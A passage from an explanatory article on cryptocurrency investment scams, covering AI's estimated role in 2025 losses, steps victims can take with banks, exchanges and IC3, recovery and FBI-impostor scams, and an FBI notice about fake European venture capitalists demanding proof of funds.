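If AI added about $1.3 billion to investment losses in 2025, preventing that increase would have saved nearly six times as much as Level Up's estimated savings, but about 85% of the reported investment losses would have remained. No developer could prevent the increase alone, since scammers can use models that nobody monitors.

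### What victims can do

Anyone who suspects a scam should stop paying at once, even if told that a "tax" or fee will release earlier payments. The FBI advises people who sent a bank transfer to contact their bank immediately and ask for a recall and any indemnification documents, which protect a bank that returns disputed money. Someone who paid in cryptocurrency should also alert the exchange they used, although it probably can't reverse the transfer.

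The next step is to file a complaint with IC3, whatever the amount, and include screenshots of the messages if possible. Victims aged 60 or over can get help with the form from the Justice Department's Elder Justice Hotline, at 833-372-8311. A complaint rarely gets cryptocurrency back, but Level Up uses IC3 data to find other victims. Careful payment records could also support a claim if the government later seizes the coins.

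Recovery scammers are likely to contact victims. The Associated Press and FRONTLINE investigation in Fortune describes how Simon, the widower who lost $800,000, tried to report the crime to police and the FBI. Another scammer then offered to connect him with the Secret Service if he paid more. The Secret Service does investigate these frauds, which would have made the offer more believable. News of billions of dollars in seized bitcoin could make such offers even more convincing.

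Level Up creates a similar problem because a genuine FBI warning also arrives as an unexpected phone call. Agents offer a way to verify who they are, but an impostor could do the same. It is safer to hang up and call the local FBI office using a number found independently, a test Jones describes in *NBC6 Responds takes you inside FBI's crypto scam stopping operation*. The FBI never asks victims to send it money, move funds to a new account or reveal a password. A familiar face on video does not prove who is calling, since scammers have used deepfakes of a senior FBI official to send victims to a fake IC3 website.

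Some newer scams also get around the usual advice to distrust an investor who won't meet in person. The FBI's *Investment Fraud Scheme Involving Cryptocurrency and Travel to Europe* (2026), a December 1 notice, describes criminals who pose as European venture capitalists and offer to invest in American technology startups. They may negotiate for months and sign contracts, then invite the founders to Amsterdam or Barcelona to complete the deal.

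The criminals ask the startup to prove that it holds cryptocurrency worth at least 10% of the investment, so a company expecting $2 million would have to show at least $200,000. They steal the cryptocurrency when the founders reveal their private keys, send the coins to a wallet the criminals control, or connect their own wallet to a malicious site.

The FBI's warning signs include "Superintelligence-generated biographies" on the investors' websites, presumably ones written by AI. A polished one is easy to miss, and many honest companies now use AI to write theirs. An investor who asks the startup for proof of funds before providing any is a more reliable warning sign.
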